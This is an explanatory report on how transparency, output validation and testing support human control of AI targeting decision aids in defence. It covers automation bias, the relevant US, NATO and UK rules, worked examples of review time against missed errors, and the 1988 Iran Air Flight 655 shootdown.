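# Transparency and validation support for human control of AI decision aids in defence

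## What a person needs to supervise an AI decision aid

An AI decision aid is a computer system that gives a person an assessment, label, ranking or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces use such aids to pick out objects in aerial images, rank approaching aircraft by threat, propose targets and compare plans. Military writers often call them decision support systems. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), includes tools as simple as a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program follows a fixed formula, so the same inputs always give the same answer. Newer aids use machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, and users may be unable to tell why an aid produced a given output.

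A decision aid needs a person to turn its output into action, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human step. Woodcock (2023) reports in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* that the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska made this distinction during a panel at a summit on military AI in The Hague.

A person supervising an AI decision aid provides human control, which is the ability to understand, question, change or stop what the system contributes to a decision, in time to make a difference. Designers can help by providing transparency and validation support. Transparency is how far a system shows its user what it is doing, why, what data it is using and how uncertain its output is. Validation support consists of features that help the user check a recommendation, such as links to sources, data dates, conflict warnings and independent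 second checks.

### From a camera image to an approved target

In an invented example, a drone films a road on the edge of a town. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, compares part of the video with patterns it learned from thousands of pictures that people had labelled. It outputs "battle tank" with a confidence score of 85%. A second program adds map coordinates, searches a database of known sites and finds an entry for a military depot. A third ranks the vehicle against other possible targets and suggests striking it with artillery. An analyst then carries out target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, and a commander approves or refuses the strike.

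The proposal on the analyst's screen combines several separate judgements into one line of text. The ICRC contrasts a tool that classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with one that predicts an enemy tank and advises a strike. Holland Michel warns that merging steps in this way can leave people with a single choice, whether or not to rely on the system. If a map puts a building in the wrong place, the mistake also carries into every later calculation about that area, which he calls a cascading error. Gregor Pavlin, an industry scientist on the Hague panel, thought people were more likely to catch a false object detection than a bad suggestion for action, because people still have to process the detection.

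A person needs more than the label to judge whether attacking the vehicle is lawful. Neil Davison of the ICRC told the same panel that detecting the shape of a tank is only a technical stand-in for a legal judgement, which also depends on how the people there are behaving and whether civilians are present. The law of armed conflict places the duty to verify targets on people.

An 85% confidence score is calibrated if 85% of all outputs with that score turn out to be right. A person supervising the system can't tell from the score alone whether it is calibrated.

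### Explaining, validating and testing

An explanation accompanies an output and describes what led the system to it. For an image classifier, it is often a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that counted most towards the label. If the colours cluster on the turret and tracks, the analyst learns what the classifier responded to, but not whether the object is a tank. A tracked farm machine with a long pipe on its roof might produce the same heatmap, and the explanation would be accurate even though the label was wrong.

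Explanations can also be inaccurate. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what determined the output. Many explanations come from a separate method that approximates the model after the fact. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that such approximations can improve a user's working understanding even if they do not replicate the model's reasoning.

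Interpretability is how well people can understand how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. In *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Schraagen calls a model transparent only if people can understand it without further explanation, which is a narrow sense of the word, close to interpretability. A display can show its data sources, their dates and its uncertainty even when the model behind it is opaque.

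Output validation means checking a particular recommendation against evidence before acting on it. To validate the tank label, the analyst looks for something that could contradict it, such as a fresh picture from another angle, a report from troops nearby, or the age of the depot entry. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when it was collected and who changed it. It helps the analyst judge how much to rely on each item.

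Testing concerns the whole system, and most of it happens before anyone relies on the system in the field. Engineers run an image classifier on images whose contents they already know and count the mistakes. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's science laboratory want forces to test again when they retrain a model or combine it with other systems. Engineers also call part of this testing "validation", which can be confused with checking an individual output. A classifier that was right about 95% of its test images may still be wrong about a particular vehicle in the field.

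| Activity | Question | Usual time | In the tank case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining an output | What led the system to this result? | With the output | Heatmap over turret and tracks |
| Validating an output | Is this result right? | Before acting on it | New image from a second sensor |
| Testing a system | How often is it right, and in what conditions? | Before fielding and after changes | Score on images with known contents |

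### Why approval alone is not control

A reviewer controls errors only if they are more likely to refuse a wrong recommendation than a right one. If the reviewer approves every recommendation, the same strikes follow as would without a reviewer. If the reviewer refuses one recommendation in ten at random, fewer strikes follow, but mistakes make up the same share of them. To control errors, the reviewer needs a way to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, enough time to use it, and the authority to refuse.

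In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on law, philosophy and psychology to set four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must be able to affect the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in command of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. The first condition rules out what they call "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or raising an objection in a workplace that disregards objections by default. The second does not require complete knowledge. An analyst who can see from a second camera that a vehicle is a harvester knows enough to reject the AI's recommendation without understanding how neural networks work.

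A NATO research group, whose work Boardman and McNeish summarise, describes human control as the ability to make informed choices in time to influence a system and its effects. An earlier NATO team had split control into six dimensions:

- freedom to choose among courses of action
- the ability to change the system's behaviour
- time to decide
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system, including the provenance and quality of its information
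- the ability to predict what it will do

All six are matters of degree. The group turned them into draft engineering requirements for designers but did not set thresholds. It left phrases such as "sufficient time" in brackets for each project to define and measure.

Where these conditions are missing, Boardman and McNeish call the result nominal human control, meaning that a person is included to satisfy a policy or take the blame but has little power over the outcome. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the same danger as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. They argue that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can detect them, and whether the available interventions work.

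Wood (2026), a philosopher who writes on military autonomy, agrees that a person with a button may lack the understanding to control anything, but argues that commanders can exercise control in advance by limiting how and against what they deploy a system. For the classifier, that might mean one valley, two hours and armoured vehicles only. Such limits reduce the places where a mistake can do harm, and they matter most when events move too fast for individual review. They help the analyst less, because the suspected tank is already inside the valley.

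Klonowska raised a more basic doubt when she told the Hague panel that the word "control" implies a person who judges independently, although in practice nobody can cleanly separate the machine's influence from the person's. For example, an analyst who has read the word "tank" looks at the picture with that word in mind.

Psychologists study a related problem called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The ICRC adds that the bias is stronger when the output fits what the user already expected, as a tank beside a depot does. It could also lead the analyst to overlook a bus that the classifier left unmarked.

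The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Blanket suspicion doesn't achieve this because it leads people to reject good advice. Gaube and colleagues place appropriate reliance among the most demanding forms of oversight, because the reviewer must remove the machine's errors without adding new ones.

### A worked example of errors and time

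Some arithmetic shows how quickly these conditions collide. All the figures in this example are invented. Let an aid produce N = 1,000 recommendations, of which a share e = 5% are wrong. The reviewer detects and refuses a share d of the wrong ones. The number of errors that the reviewer approves is then

N · e · (1 − d)

There are 50 wrong recommendations to find. Assume that a quick look catches a fifth of them and a careful check catches four fifths.

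| Time per recommendation | Assumed d | Errors approved | Total review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.2 | 40 | about 8 hours |
| 10 minutes | 0.8 | 10 | about 167 hours |

The careful check prevents 30 more errors and takes roughly 158 more hours, or a little over five hours for each additional error prevented. Whether that time is justified depends on the harm an error would do, and five hours is very little if the error would kill a family. But armed forces buy these aids largely for speed. Holland Michel cites estimates that some target searches could shrink from hours to minutes, and an older experiment in which a planning tool cut a 16-hour process to 20 minutes. A headquarters that adopts an aid to save time will be reluctant to use that time to check it.

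Good validation support can ease the trade-off between review time and missed errors. Suppose a conflict warning marks 100 of the 1,000 recommendations because a second source disagrees with them, and those 100 contain 40 of the 50 errors. The reviewer spends ten minutes on each marked case and 30 seconds on each of the rest. The review takes about 24 hours and misses 16 errors, eight from each group. This gives nearly all the benefit of reviewing every case slowly, in about a seventh of the time. The danger is that reviewers come to treat unmarked cases as safe, which is again automation bias.

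Displays also take time to read. Woodcock records that Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher in human-machine teaming, told a panel that users who cannot explain how a system reached its result may follow it blindly, but that too much information leaves them no time to consider it. He suggested giving brief explanations, or showing the arguments for and against each option instead of a single top choice.

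The share d also leaves something out. A reviewer who refuses 80% of everything achieves d = 0.8, and in the process discards 760 of the 950 correct recommendations. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, keeps the two matters apart. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer refuses and F the share of correct ones that the reviewer refuses. Sensitivity, the ability to tell them apart, is

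z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. With H and F both at 0.8, sensitivity is zero. With H = 0.8 and F = 0.1 it is about 2.1, and the reviewer discards only 95 correct recommendations. The theory's other quantity, the criterion, is how much evidence a person wants before refusing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies this method to AI advice and warns that the design of an interface can shift users' criterion while their overall accuracy stays the same. Domain experts were not immune.

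Even this fuller account covers only what the aid put forward. Anything it failed to flag never enters the thousand.

### When the evidence shares the fault

Extra review time raises d only if it gives the reviewer information that could expose the error. In the depot example, the army might have left the site years ago and a bus company moved in, without anyone updating the database. The aid would then rank the vehicle higher because of the old entry, and the display would cite that entry in support. The citation would be real and the explanation faithful, and an analyst could reread the entry for hours and find nothing wrong with it. Out-of-date records of this kind became a public issue after the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

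The formula can take this into account. Let s be the share of wrong recommendations that come from a fault in the same source as the displayed evidence, and assume that the reviewer can detect none of these. The number of approved errors becomes

N · e · [s + (1 − s)(1 − d)]

If careful reading cannot reveal 40% of the 50 errors (s = 0.4, an invented value) and the reviewer detects 80% of the rest (d = 0.8), the reviewer approves 26 errors, instead of the 10 they would approve if s were 0. Even a reviewer who detected all the others would still approve 20, however long they spent reading.

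Transparency can show an analyst that an output needs checking. A collection date beside the depot entry would show that the record is old, and a list of sources might show that three apparently separate reports all copy that record. But to find out what is on the site today, the analyst needs evidence with a different origin, such as a new photograph. The ICRC therefore asks for systems that let users cross-check an output against another source of information, and for time to deliberate.

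A second source is more independent, and so a better check, the less likely it is to be misled by the same fault as the first. Two cameras may both fail in smoke, and a second classifier trained on the same pictures will probably repeat the first one's mistakes. A heat sensor, however, may expose a good decoy that looks real on every camera.

### Tested reliability or explanation

Some researchers think the demand for explanation is misplaced. The fullest version of this argument comes from medicine. Doctors prescribe lithium and metformin, although nobody fully understands how they work, because trials show that they are effective. Soldiers likewise trust a rangefinder without understanding its circuits. On this view, money should go to testing, and a preference for simpler, more explainable models may reduce accuracy and therefore lead to deaths. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*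 (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies to critics who had called that preference a "lethal prejudice". The dispute is not close to resolution. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that combatants need to predict when a system will work and when it will fail, and that they learn this by training with it, much as handlers learn to work with animals. Explanations, in his view, mainly serve the engineers who design and repair the system. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heatmaps of the same dog photograph look almost identical, though one explains the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". Wood also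 expects short explanations to omit what matters and long ones to overwhelm people in combat. A soldier who has seen a system perform well may come to read its explanations as justifications.

These are good reasons to distrust heatmaps, but they apply much less to a date stamp or a second sensor, because neither describes the model's reasoning.

The main reply to the drug comparison is that conditions in use come to differ from test conditions. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen say that a drug's measured effect often carries over from trial to clinic, while a model may fail in another hospital in the same city. Their example is a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting.

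War makes drift worse because an opponent tries to cause it. Schraagen adds that armed forces often have too little data to begin with. In 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental target-recognition program that performed well under ideal conditions but very poorly when the sensor and viewing angle changed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, its true success rate was more like 25%. "It was confidently wrong," Simpson said, in a remark that Military Times repeated in 2026. A reviewer who trusted the 90% figure would have expected about 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and received about 750. One experimental program cannot establish a general failure rate, but this one shows that a confidence score may be very unreliable outside the conditions that produced it.

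However, drift does not prove that explanations help. Blackman and Veerapen point out that a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and that users can spot a mismatch by comparing the current case with the model's training data. If the analyst is working at dusk in snow, a note that developers tested the classifier in desert daylight would be more useful than any heatmap. That note is a form of transparency, and people who rely on testing need it as much as anyone. They also need output validation, because they can use test results to estimate roughly how many recommendations will be wrong, but not to identify which ones. The drug comparison has another weakness here, because a doctor can monitor the patient and stop the treatment, whereas nobody can recall a shell after firing it.

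Experiments have so far produced mixed results on whether any of these features improves soldiers' decisions. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre noted that there was no evidence yet that AI labels on images reduce soldiers' errors, although people assume they will.

One cautious response is to limit the aid to narrow tasks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force official Cropsey favours uses in which operators still have a good idea of what the answer should look like and can second-guess the system. Their own sense of the answer then serves as an independent check. This check weakens as aids take on work that no person could do unaided, and many of the aids that armed forces most want would do such work.

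## What military rules require of transparency and checking

The law of armed conflict binds the people who plan and approve attacks, whatever tools they use. Defence ministries and alliances add policies for those who design, buy and test the tools. The law sets strict rules for checking targets but does not mention screens or software. Some policies cover displays in detail, but the most detailed one excludes many decision aids.

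### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it said that "feasible" meant "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions to protect civilians.

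The information a commander must be shown depends on the decision the commander has to make. To judge whether the suspected tank beside the depot is a lawful target, a commander needs to know what the vehicle and the site are being used for now, and who is nearby. The commander also needs to know how old each piece of information is, where it came from and what remains in doubt. The duty to cancel lasts until the attack is over, so if new information contradicts the label, a warning has to reach someone who can still stop the strike.

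Decision aids can also make more checking feasible, for example by searching thousands of records in seconds. If a drone overhead could take a new picture in five minutes, it is hard to argue that looking was not feasible just because the aid produced its recommendation in two seconds. But if the target is a tank about to fire, waiting five minutes for a picture is not feasible.

Outdated records caused a well-known failure long before machine learning. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but got its location wrong. The databases they used as a check didn't reveal the mistake because they still listed the embassy at an old address. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal called the duty to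 verify "high but not absolute". It held that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. It advised against holding the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible, because others had given them wrong information. The law may therefore excuse a commander who was misled by a database, so it is all the more important to design the database and its display well.

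The ICRC's recommendations on decision support systems serve the same duty. The organisation recommends cross-checking against another source, allowing time to deliberate, and using such tools to support human decision-makers, not replace them. It takes a stricter position on autonomous weapons, calling on states to ban any whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

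### Directive 3000.09 on displays and explanation

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its general standard is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators" and to provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are meant to help operators make informed decisions about engaging targets. As an example of an understandable interface, the directive describes one that shows which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.

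These requirements mostly concern the state of the machine. A display could show the analyst that the classifier is running, that the camera link is good and that the next step is theirs, without showing that the depot entry is six years old. Confusion about what a weapon will do next is dangerous, but removing it does not help an operator who believes a wrong label.

Another clause of the directive requires designers to make a weapon's technology and data "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", in proportion to the harm a mistake could do. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, noted that this clause was new and linked it to deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that are often hard to explain. The clause requires staff to be able to explain the technology, but does not require the system to explain each output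 to its user. A programme might comply by training a few engineers and keeping good documents, even if the operator sees only "battle tank, 85%". The directive does not specify whether operators count as "relevant personnel".

The directive is firmer about proof. Before some autonomous weapons can be fielded, three senior officials must approve them and verify that developers have demonstrated that the interface and training allow people to exercise judgement, and that someone is monitoring for changes in the data the system receives. The directive also lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of a system failure, so a misleading display is a fault for engineers to fix even if the operator took the final action.

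### Which rules cover decision aids

Directive 3000.09 applies to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and the functions it allows them to automate include "cuing potential targets to operators". It does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems "that are not weapon systems". The tank classifier would therefore fall under the directive if engineers built it into an armed drone, but probably not if it ran at a headquarters on video from an unarmed drone, even though its label could lead to the same artillery strike.

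It is uncertain whether the directive covers targeting software, because it uses the Department's dictionary definition of a weapon system, which includes the related equipment a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could argue that targeting software is part of that equipment. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would remove the doubt by treating the software-run chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. US senator Gallego (2026) has asked the Pentagon how the next version of the directive will prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by weapons.

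A decision aid that leaves the choice of target to the operator is exempt from the senior review, even if it is built into a weapon. The directive's general rules on interfaces, testing and legal review still apply to it.

The Department's five AI principles, adopted in February 2020, apply more broadly, to all its AI. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", supported by auditable methods, data sources and documentation. This amounts to provenance for the model, a record of how engineers built it and from what data. The principle does not clearly require provenance for a single recommendation, such as the date of the depot entry.

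NATO's principles, which defence ministers adopted in 2021, also cover AI in general. Under "explainability and traceability", applications must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and NATO or its members must have ways to verify and validate them. The principles are a political commitment, so members apply them through their own national rules.

In Britain those rules are in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. It puts into practice five principles that the ministry published in 2022 and makes named senior officers responsible for doing so. The "understanding" principle requires relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems "and their outputs", and designers to build in the means for this. The mention of outputs makes the British text more relevant to the analyst's problem than the American or NATO ones, because understanding an output takes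 more than a manual about the model. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, summarises the British position on control as "appropriate human oversight".

| Text | Operative words | Does it cover a stand-alone decision aid? | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | "do everything feasible to verify" | Yes, through the duties of its users | 1977 |
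| US Directive 3000.09 | "readily understandable to trained operators" | Probably not | January 2023, with an update ordered in June 2026 |
| US AI principles ("traceable") | "an appropriate understanding of the technology" | Yes | 2020, repeated in the 2023 directive |
| NATO principles | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Yes | 2021, revised July 2024 |
| UK JSP 936 and the 2022 principles | "and their outputs" | Yes | Version 1.1, November 2024 |

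The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter requirements, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For the high-risk systems the Act covers, Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output, and Article 14 requires that human overseers can stay aware of automation bias. A company that sells the same image classifier to a border police force and to an army may therefore have to give the police explanations that it does not have to give the army.

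### Whether a decision aid needs a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this obligation covers decision aids.

On the narrow reading, a decision aid doesn't need weapons review because it injures nobody itself. A person decides, a separate weapon does the damage, and existing rules already cover both. Armies don't send maps or radios for weapons review, and suppliers may update software every few weeks, faster than lawyers could examine it. American practice fits this reading, since Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but doesn't cover systems that are not weapons.

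On the wide reading, "means or method" must cover more than weapons, because otherwise the drafters would not have needed the words. A program that ranks people or buildings for attack can influence who dies more than a new type of shell does. Klonowska, the legal researcher who spoke on the Hague panel, has argued in the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* that states should review decision support systems as well as weapons.

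The word "method" is the best support for the wide reading. Unlike poison gas, an aid is rarely unlawful in itself, but a plan for using it might be, for example if it gives analysts 20 seconds per target and no second source, so that they cannot take the precautions Article 57 requires. A review could find this problem before the first strike, while the buyer can still change the display or the staffing. This is a reason to review aids that propose or rank targets, but it gives little reason to review one that forecasts the weather.

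### The American changes of 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" force. It also ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied a reassessment of earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Suppliers can therefore no longer make human review of each output a condition of their licences, so any such requirement has to come from the law or the Pentagon's own rules.

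The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The 2023 text governs until a new one replaces it.

Under the memorandum, AI for national security must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The list does not include explainability. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it when needed. Monitoring a system requires seeing some of what it does, so the definition implies some transparency. But a force can monitor outcomes by counting its mistakes after strikes, which does not help anyone check a target beforehand.

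Other parts of the memorandum could make checking easier. Suppliers must not be able to make material changes to a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which matters because a changed model may no longer match its test results. The memorandum also orders standard test methods and a training curriculum that covers the limits of AI. But it rescinds the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance that accompanied it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the change as reversing multiple oversight requirements.

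In the same month, a Senate committee proposed more detailed duties in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require autonomous weapons and related military AI to give controllers adequate monitoring data and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. The target-selection records would mainly help investigators, but a display could show the same information to an analyst before a strike.

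### Turning a phrase into a test

"Readily understandable to trained operators" does not specify which operators, what they have to do, how quickly or how well. Directive 3000.09 addresses the general problem by requiring two Pentagon offices to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the AI principles. The NATO group that drafted requirements for human control left such values in brackets for each project to fill in. Numerical interface requirements are not unusual, and the Pentagon's human engineering standard, MIL-STD-1472, already sets measurable limits for features such as character size and control spacing.

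Suppose a team is buying the tank-finding aid and fills in the gaps with the values below, all of them invented.

| | Knowing what the system will do | Judging a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| User group | 30 analysts who have passed the standard course and did not help to build the aid | The same 30 analysts |
| Task | State which of the next steps are the analyst's and which are the system's | Name the oldest source behind the recommendation, then accept or refuse it |
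| Time limit | 15 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Pass mark | 95% of answers correct | 90% of sources named correctly, at least 80% of wrong recommendations refused, and at most 10% of correct ones refused |

An aid could pass one of the two tasks and fail the other, because the 15-second task tests the directive's own example of an understandable interface, while the 90-second task tests the purpose behind that example, which is an informed decision about a target.

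For the longer task, each analyst sees 40 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. The testers plant errors of the kinds that occur in the field, such as an outdated depot entry or a snow picture from a system trained on desert images. Some errors should come from a source that the display repeats, so that the display shows the same wrong information. If 40% of the errors are of this kind, analysts who have only the display can detect at most 60% of the wrong recommendations, and the aid will fail the test. It should fail, because a clearer layout would not give them independent evidence.

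The pass mark also needs a margin for chance. An analyst who refuses 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations scores 80%, but with so few cases the analyst's true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 58% and 92%. Thirty analysts produce 600 such judgements. These are not fully independent, because a careful analyst tends to be careful every time. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of judgements by

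1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgements per analyst and ρ measures how similar one analyst's judgements are to each other. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, and the 600 judgements are worth about 207 independent ones. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 80%, the testers would have to observe a rate of about 85%. A contract that gives only "80%" invites an argument about this after the trial.

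Half the recommendations in this trial are wrong, but in use it might be one in twenty. People look harder when they expect errors, so the trial will make the display seem better than it is. Showing each analyst 20 errors at the realistic rate would take 400 recommendations, or ten hours at 90 seconds each, so a programme might use the short trial during development and spread the long one over several shifts before fielding. The testers also need a comparison group that judges the same cases with only a label and a score, because otherwise a pass might show only that the analysts are good at their jobs.

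No standard sets the 80% figure, so someone with authority has to decide how many wrong recommendations to allow. A level that is tolerable for choosing where to send a patrol may be indefensible for choosing what to bomb.

### Whether anyone can enforce the rules

Critics object that rules built on words like "appropriate" and "relevant" cannot be enforced, because someone could call almost any display appropriate and outsiders seldom learn what the Pentagon decided. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), and the outlet still found the Department "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026. The directive lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit such waivers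 and make its reviews transparent.

A weapon also needs no senior review if the Department intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous system, even if it can operate fully autonomously. Just Security notes that forces field some such weapons as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. The 2026 memorandum expressly creates no enforceable rights, so an injured party cannot rely on it in court. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observe that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command and not with external regulators.

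Defenders of the principles reply that the principles have their effect earlier, when engineers write specifications and testers decide what to measure. A supplier that fails a contractual test may not get paid, even if philosophers dispute what "appropriate" means. Congress also has some leverage. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in an archive of AI laws, describes an enacted provision on notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09, which also covers legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

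The reply holds only where someone has turned the principle into a requirement and someone else has the staff to test whether it is met. The Senate committee's draft would give much of the testing to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds in the same year. The principles cover stand-alone decision aids, but the directive's requirement for a demonstrated interface before fielding probably does not, so a buyer who wants that demonstration has to write it into the contract.

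## Air-defence shootdowns and a display built to show evidence

Armed forces worried about displays and checks well before they used machine learning. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an airliner, and in 2003 American missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The computers sorted radar contacts by rules that engineers had written, not with opaque neural networks. The warship's computer held correct data, but the crew did not act on it. The missile crews acted on wrong classifications and had very little to check them against.

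### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship destroyed the airliner with about 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, that recorded each contact's position, height and radio codes second by second, so they could compare the crew's memories with the computer's data from the same moment.

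According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It stayed inside its airway, a corridor 20 miles wide, and sent out a civilian code the whole time. But the ship's captain, Will Rogers, believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards him.

The belief that the airliner was a fighter began with a stray radio code. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship or battery sends a signal and an aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Both civil and military aircraft send Mode III replies, but only military aircraft send Mode II replies. A Vincennes operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and read its replies on a separate control unit. The unit accepted replies only from a set area, which the operator had to move by hand to follow the aircraft. He did not move it for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew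 on, and the unit picked up a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, because atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far.

The operator announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and someone typed "F-14" beside the airliner's symbol on a large shared screen. The tactical information coordinator repeated the IFF check and received only Mode III, yet he too became convinced that the aircraft was a fighter. Aegis's central record never contained a Mode II reply from the airliner. The label didn't show its source, so an officer looking at the screen couldn't see that it was based on one momentary reading.

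The mistake about height had a different cause. Rogers and his main advisers sat in front of four screens, each 42 inches square, that showed a map with a symbol for every contact. These screens could show course and speed but not height in real time. Height appeared as a number on a small text readout at each console. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to read the number, remember it and read it again.

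When the aircraft came within about 15 miles, the coordinator began calling out updates during every break on the voice circuit, and he reported that the aircraft was descending. Other crew members also later remembered a descent.

| Distance from the ship | Height on the tapes | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet, the highest it reached |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
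| 12 nautical miles | 12,370 feet | Hearing of a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The inquiry never fully explained the gap. The coordinator may have swapped the figures for distance and altitude, or called out decreasing distances that his listeners mistook for altitudes. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit that belief. Some of the memories were also out of order. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after a missile hit it, as it fell to the sea.

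No senior officer checked the reports of a descent against an altitude readout. The captain's adviser on air defence had a readout in front of him, and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that a quick look would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser testified that he trusted the people reporting and "had no reason to doubt them". Captain Rogers had his own display set to the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, the ship was turning hard at 30 knots, and books were falling off desks. When he decided to fire, he had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and the first report of a descent had come only 20 to 30 seconds earlier.

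Some people judged the aircraft correctly. One officer on Vincennes saw that it was climbing, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, crew members thought the aircraft was a pilgrimage flight. They remembered telling an officer, but he did not recall hearing it. The captain of Sides judged the aircraft harmless, though his decision was easier because it was not heading for his ship.

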